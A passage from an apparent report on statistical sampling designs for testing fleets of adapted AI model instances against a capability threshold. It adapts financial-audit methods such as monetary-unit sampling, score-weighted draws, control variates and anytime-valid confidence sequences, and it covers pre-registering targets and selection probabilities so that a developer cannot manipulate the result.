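After taking out the certainty items, auditors can also recalculate the sampling interval based on the money that is left. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of spending from EU funds, requires this in its standard monetary-unit method.

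Recalculating matters when use is very uneven. In the fleet of 1,000 instances where 20 handle 80 percent of the interactions, 60 selections by volume reach those 20 and only about 12 of the others. If the testers can run 60 tests, they can test all 20 and use the other 40 tests on the remaining 980, which raises a small instance's chance of selection from 1.2 to about 4.1 percent.

In the larger invented fleet, no instance is large enough to be a certainty item at 60 selections. With a budget of 200, the testers could test all 100 heavy instances and make 100 draws by volume from the rest. The standard error of the interaction-weighted share would be about 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for 200 ordinary draws by volume. The standard error of the number of over-threshold instances would be about 224, compared with 84 for 200 uniform draws, because the light instances still have very small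 chances of being selected.

The regulation also lets auditors use professional judgment to add smaller items to the fully checked group. AI testers could do the same with instances that worry them for a known reason, such as a new copy that has the skill library of a very capable one. The PCAOB excludes items that the auditor examines in full from those subject to sampling. The testers must therefore report results from these instances separately and not treat them as typical of the fleet.

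Instances with no interactions also need their own treatment. Under the regulation, auditors put items with zero or negative values in a separate population and calculate no error rate for it. That would be too lenient for AI instances, because an instance with no interactions may still have started with imported memories or further training. The testers could first separate those instances from new ones with empty memories and no further training. The second group is just the base model, so one set of tests covers all the instances in it that have the same tools.

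Suppose 500 new instances started with imported memories, and the testers draw 20 of them uniformly and find none over the threshold. The 95 percent upper limit on the share over the threshold is then 13.9 percent, or about 70 instances. This is not very reassuring, but the volume-weighted sample places no limit on them at all. Testing the largest instances in full likewise identifies only the most capable of those.

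### Using a predicted score

Testers may know more about an instance than its volume. For example, what its memory system retains and how widely it searches were useful signs of risk in the memory experiments. Testers could combine such facts into a score that predicts which instances are over the threshold.

In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) worked out how auditors can use such scores. They imagine an auditor with an AI tool that reads receipts and predicts how much of each transaction is false. The tool may have done well on other companies, but the auditor can't assume it will do well on this one.

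Write π for a transaction's share of the total book value and f for the fraction of it that is false. The target is the sum of π × f, the false fraction of all the money. By the measure of progress that Shekhar and colleagues use, the best selection chances are proportional to π × f. Every draw then gives the same estimate and the variance is zero, just as when errors are exactly proportional to book value. But an auditor who knew f would have no need to sample, so they propose two substitutes:

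- **prop-M** draws in proportion to π. This is monetary-unit sampling, except that the auditor draws one item at a time and never draws the same item twice.
- **prop-MS** draws in proportion to π × S, where S is the predicted value of f.

Prop-MS is clearly better when the scores are accurate, but an inaccurate score can leave a badly misstated transaction with almost no chance of selection, or none if the score is zero. Shekhar and colleagues therefore use prop-MS only where the auditor knows how far the scores can be from the truth.

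In other cases, the auditor keeps the volume weighting and uses the scores afterwards, as a control variate. Because every transaction has a score, the auditor can calculate the average score to expect from the draws. Suppose it is 0.05 but the drawn transactions average 0.08. The sample probably contains too many bad transactions, so the auditor lowers the estimate by some fraction of the 0.03 difference. The earlier draws determine that fraction. It is large if scores and errors have moved together and shrinks towards zero if they have been unrelated, so a useless score does little harm.

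### Stopping when the answer is clear

An auditor who planned 60 checks may want to stop at 40 if the answer already looks clear. Ordinary 95 percent limits don't allow this, because they hold only for a sample size fixed in advance, and an auditor who looks after every draw has many chances to stop when the result is misleading. Shekhar and colleagues instead compute a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each draw, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value.

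The method uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the target, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if it were correct. Suppose the value is 10 percent of interactions handled by over-threshold instances, and the testers draw by volume, with repeats allowed to keep the sums simple. The gambler stakes half of the money on each draw being clean, meaning that the instance is not over the threshold. A clean draw pays a ninth of the stake, and any other draw loses it. Each clean draw multiplies the money by about 1.056, so 56 in a row take it past $20. If 10 percent were correct, the chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 1 in 20, so the testers can now rule out 10 percent. The interval consists of the values not yet ruled out.

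A gambler who staked everything on each draw would need only 29 clean draws but would lose everything at the first over-threshold instance, so much of the technical work is in choosing how much to stake on each draw.

Shekhar and colleagues tested these methods on simulated ledgers in which the large transactions were, on average, between 10 and 1,000 times the size of the small ones. In some ledgers, 40 to 50 percent of the large transactions and at most 1 percent of the small ones were false, and in others these rates were reversed. The prop-M intervals were narrower than those from uniform sampling in all four setups, and the difference was greatest when only a few transactions were large. In its basic form, uniform sampling had to check every transaction before the interval narrowed to 5 points.

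When the scores were within 10 percent of the truth, prop-MS needed fewer checks than prop-M. When the quality of the scores was unknown, the control variate saved more checks as the scores tracked the errors more closely, and it had less influence when they didn't track them.

A further test used the prices of 21,616 houses sold in King County, Washington, as book values. Both versions of prop-M, with and without the control variate, needed far fewer checks than uniform sampling. Scores that correlated at 0.82 with the errors helped more than scores that correlated at 0.71. But the errors were artificial. Shekhar and colleagues generated most of them with a model that used the houses' features, then trained the scoring tool on the same features, so real misstatements are probably harder to predict.

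### When prediction backfires

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, tested these methods on real labeling errors. They used four sets of records in which experts or later reviewers had corrected the labels, including 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The task was to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5 percent confidence. Every record counts equally here, so prop-M is the same as uniform sampling. The table gives the median number of checks across 100 runs.

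| Method | Kenyan wildlife | CIFAR-10N photographs | ImageNet photographs | Words in news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prop-MS | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| prop-M with control variate | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Lin and colleagues' method, uniform draws | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Lin and colleagues' method, score-based draws | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |

Sampling in proportion to the predicted chance of an error did very badly on two of the four sets. The control variate was safer, but a quarter of its runs on the news text failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks.

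The last two rows differ only in how the auditor picks records, so they are the fairest test of what a score adds. The score saved 26 percent of the checks on the wildlife records and 4 percent on the news text. Lin and colleagues get these savings without the disasters partly because they mix in draws that ignore the score, as in the half-and-half design. They also weight by the predicted spread of the outcome instead of its predicted average. If e is the predicted chance of an error, the weight is √(e(1 − e)). A record with a 50 percent chance of an error is then five times as likely to be drawn as one with a 1 percent chance, whereas prop-MS would make it fifty times as likely.

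Suppose a fleet has a heavy instance with 5,000 interactions and a predicted 10 percent chance of being over the threshold, and a light one with ten interactions, an imported skill library and a predicted 50 percent chance. To estimate the interaction-weighted share, the same rule gives them weights of 5,000 × 0.3 = 1,500 and 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the light instance remains very unlikely to be picked. To estimate the instance share, the rule ignores interaction counts, and the weights are 0.3 and 0.5. A good score therefore helps testers find light over-threshold instances only if they have also chosen a target that gives those instances enough weight.

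Other researchers have used similar ideas to test AI models, mostly to choose which questions to ask or which answers experts should grade. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), score-based selection reduced expert grading by an average of 22.9 percent at equal precision. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) adjust the mix of uniform and score-based draws according to the quality of the scores, so that the estimate is never worse than under uniform sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that this method's confidence intervals hold only at a fixed sample size unless the method is extended.

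Hsu and Shekhar (2026) report less encouraging results in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used the records of earlier models to predict which benchmark questions a new model would get right, then used simulated data to compare several rules for choosing the next question. No rule was best throughout, and uniform sampling was often competitive. One reason is that when some questions are very unlikely to be selected, the imaginary gambler has to keep every bet small to avoid going broke if one of them is drawn, so the evidence builds slowly.

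Hsu and Shekhar also explain why they could not directly reuse the 2023 sampling rule, which needs a known weight for each item. A fleet has such weights when the target is the interaction-weighted share, but when the target is a plain count of instances, testers lack them, as they do with a benchmark. None of these studies selects among adapted instances, so how much testing a score would save there is unknown.

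Lin and colleagues estimated the average accuracy of the three worst-labelled categories out of ten, without knowing beforehand which three those were. This took a median of 3,850 checks, compared with 6,550 under uniform sampling, even though 70 percent of the selection probability did not depend on the scores. The method works because the set has 50,000 photographs in only ten categories, so the photographs they check can stand for the others in the same category. No other instance can stand for a uniquely capable one, so testers will probably find it only if its score leads them to it.

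### Fixing the target and the chances beforehand

All of these estimates divide each result by the instance's chance of selection, so testers have to know that chance. If a tester adds an instance because its operator seemed evasive and later counts it as a random draw, nobody can work out its chance of selection. The tester can still examine it, but it belongs in the group that testers check in full.

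Testers may change the instances' chances of selection between draws if they base the new chances only on past results and record them before the next draw. For example, after finding an over-threshold instance with an imported library, they may want to examine more instances of that kind. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) sets much the same conditions for its guarantees, which require known audit probabilities and decisions made in the stated order.

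A record also stops a developer from redrawing the sample until the result is favorable. If over-threshold instances handle 5 percent of interactions, a sample of 60 draws weighted by volume will include none of them 4.6 percent of the time. A developer who draws ten such samples has about a 38 percent chance of getting at least one with no over-threshold instances to publish. The developer could prevent this by giving an outsider the list of instances, their interaction counts, the formula for selection probabilities and the random seed before testing starts.

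The target should also be set in advance, because a developer who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever share is lower. The rule for instances that the testers can't open, perhaps because a customer refuses, should be set in advance too. In exceptional cases, the EU regulation lets auditors replace or exclude items whose documents are missing, while the Irish standard counts an item as misstated if there is no other way to check it. Suppose customers refuse access to six of 60 instances drawn by volume, and none of the other 54 is over the threshold. The estimated interaction-weighted share over the threshold is zero if the testers exclude the six, and 10 percent if they count them as over it.
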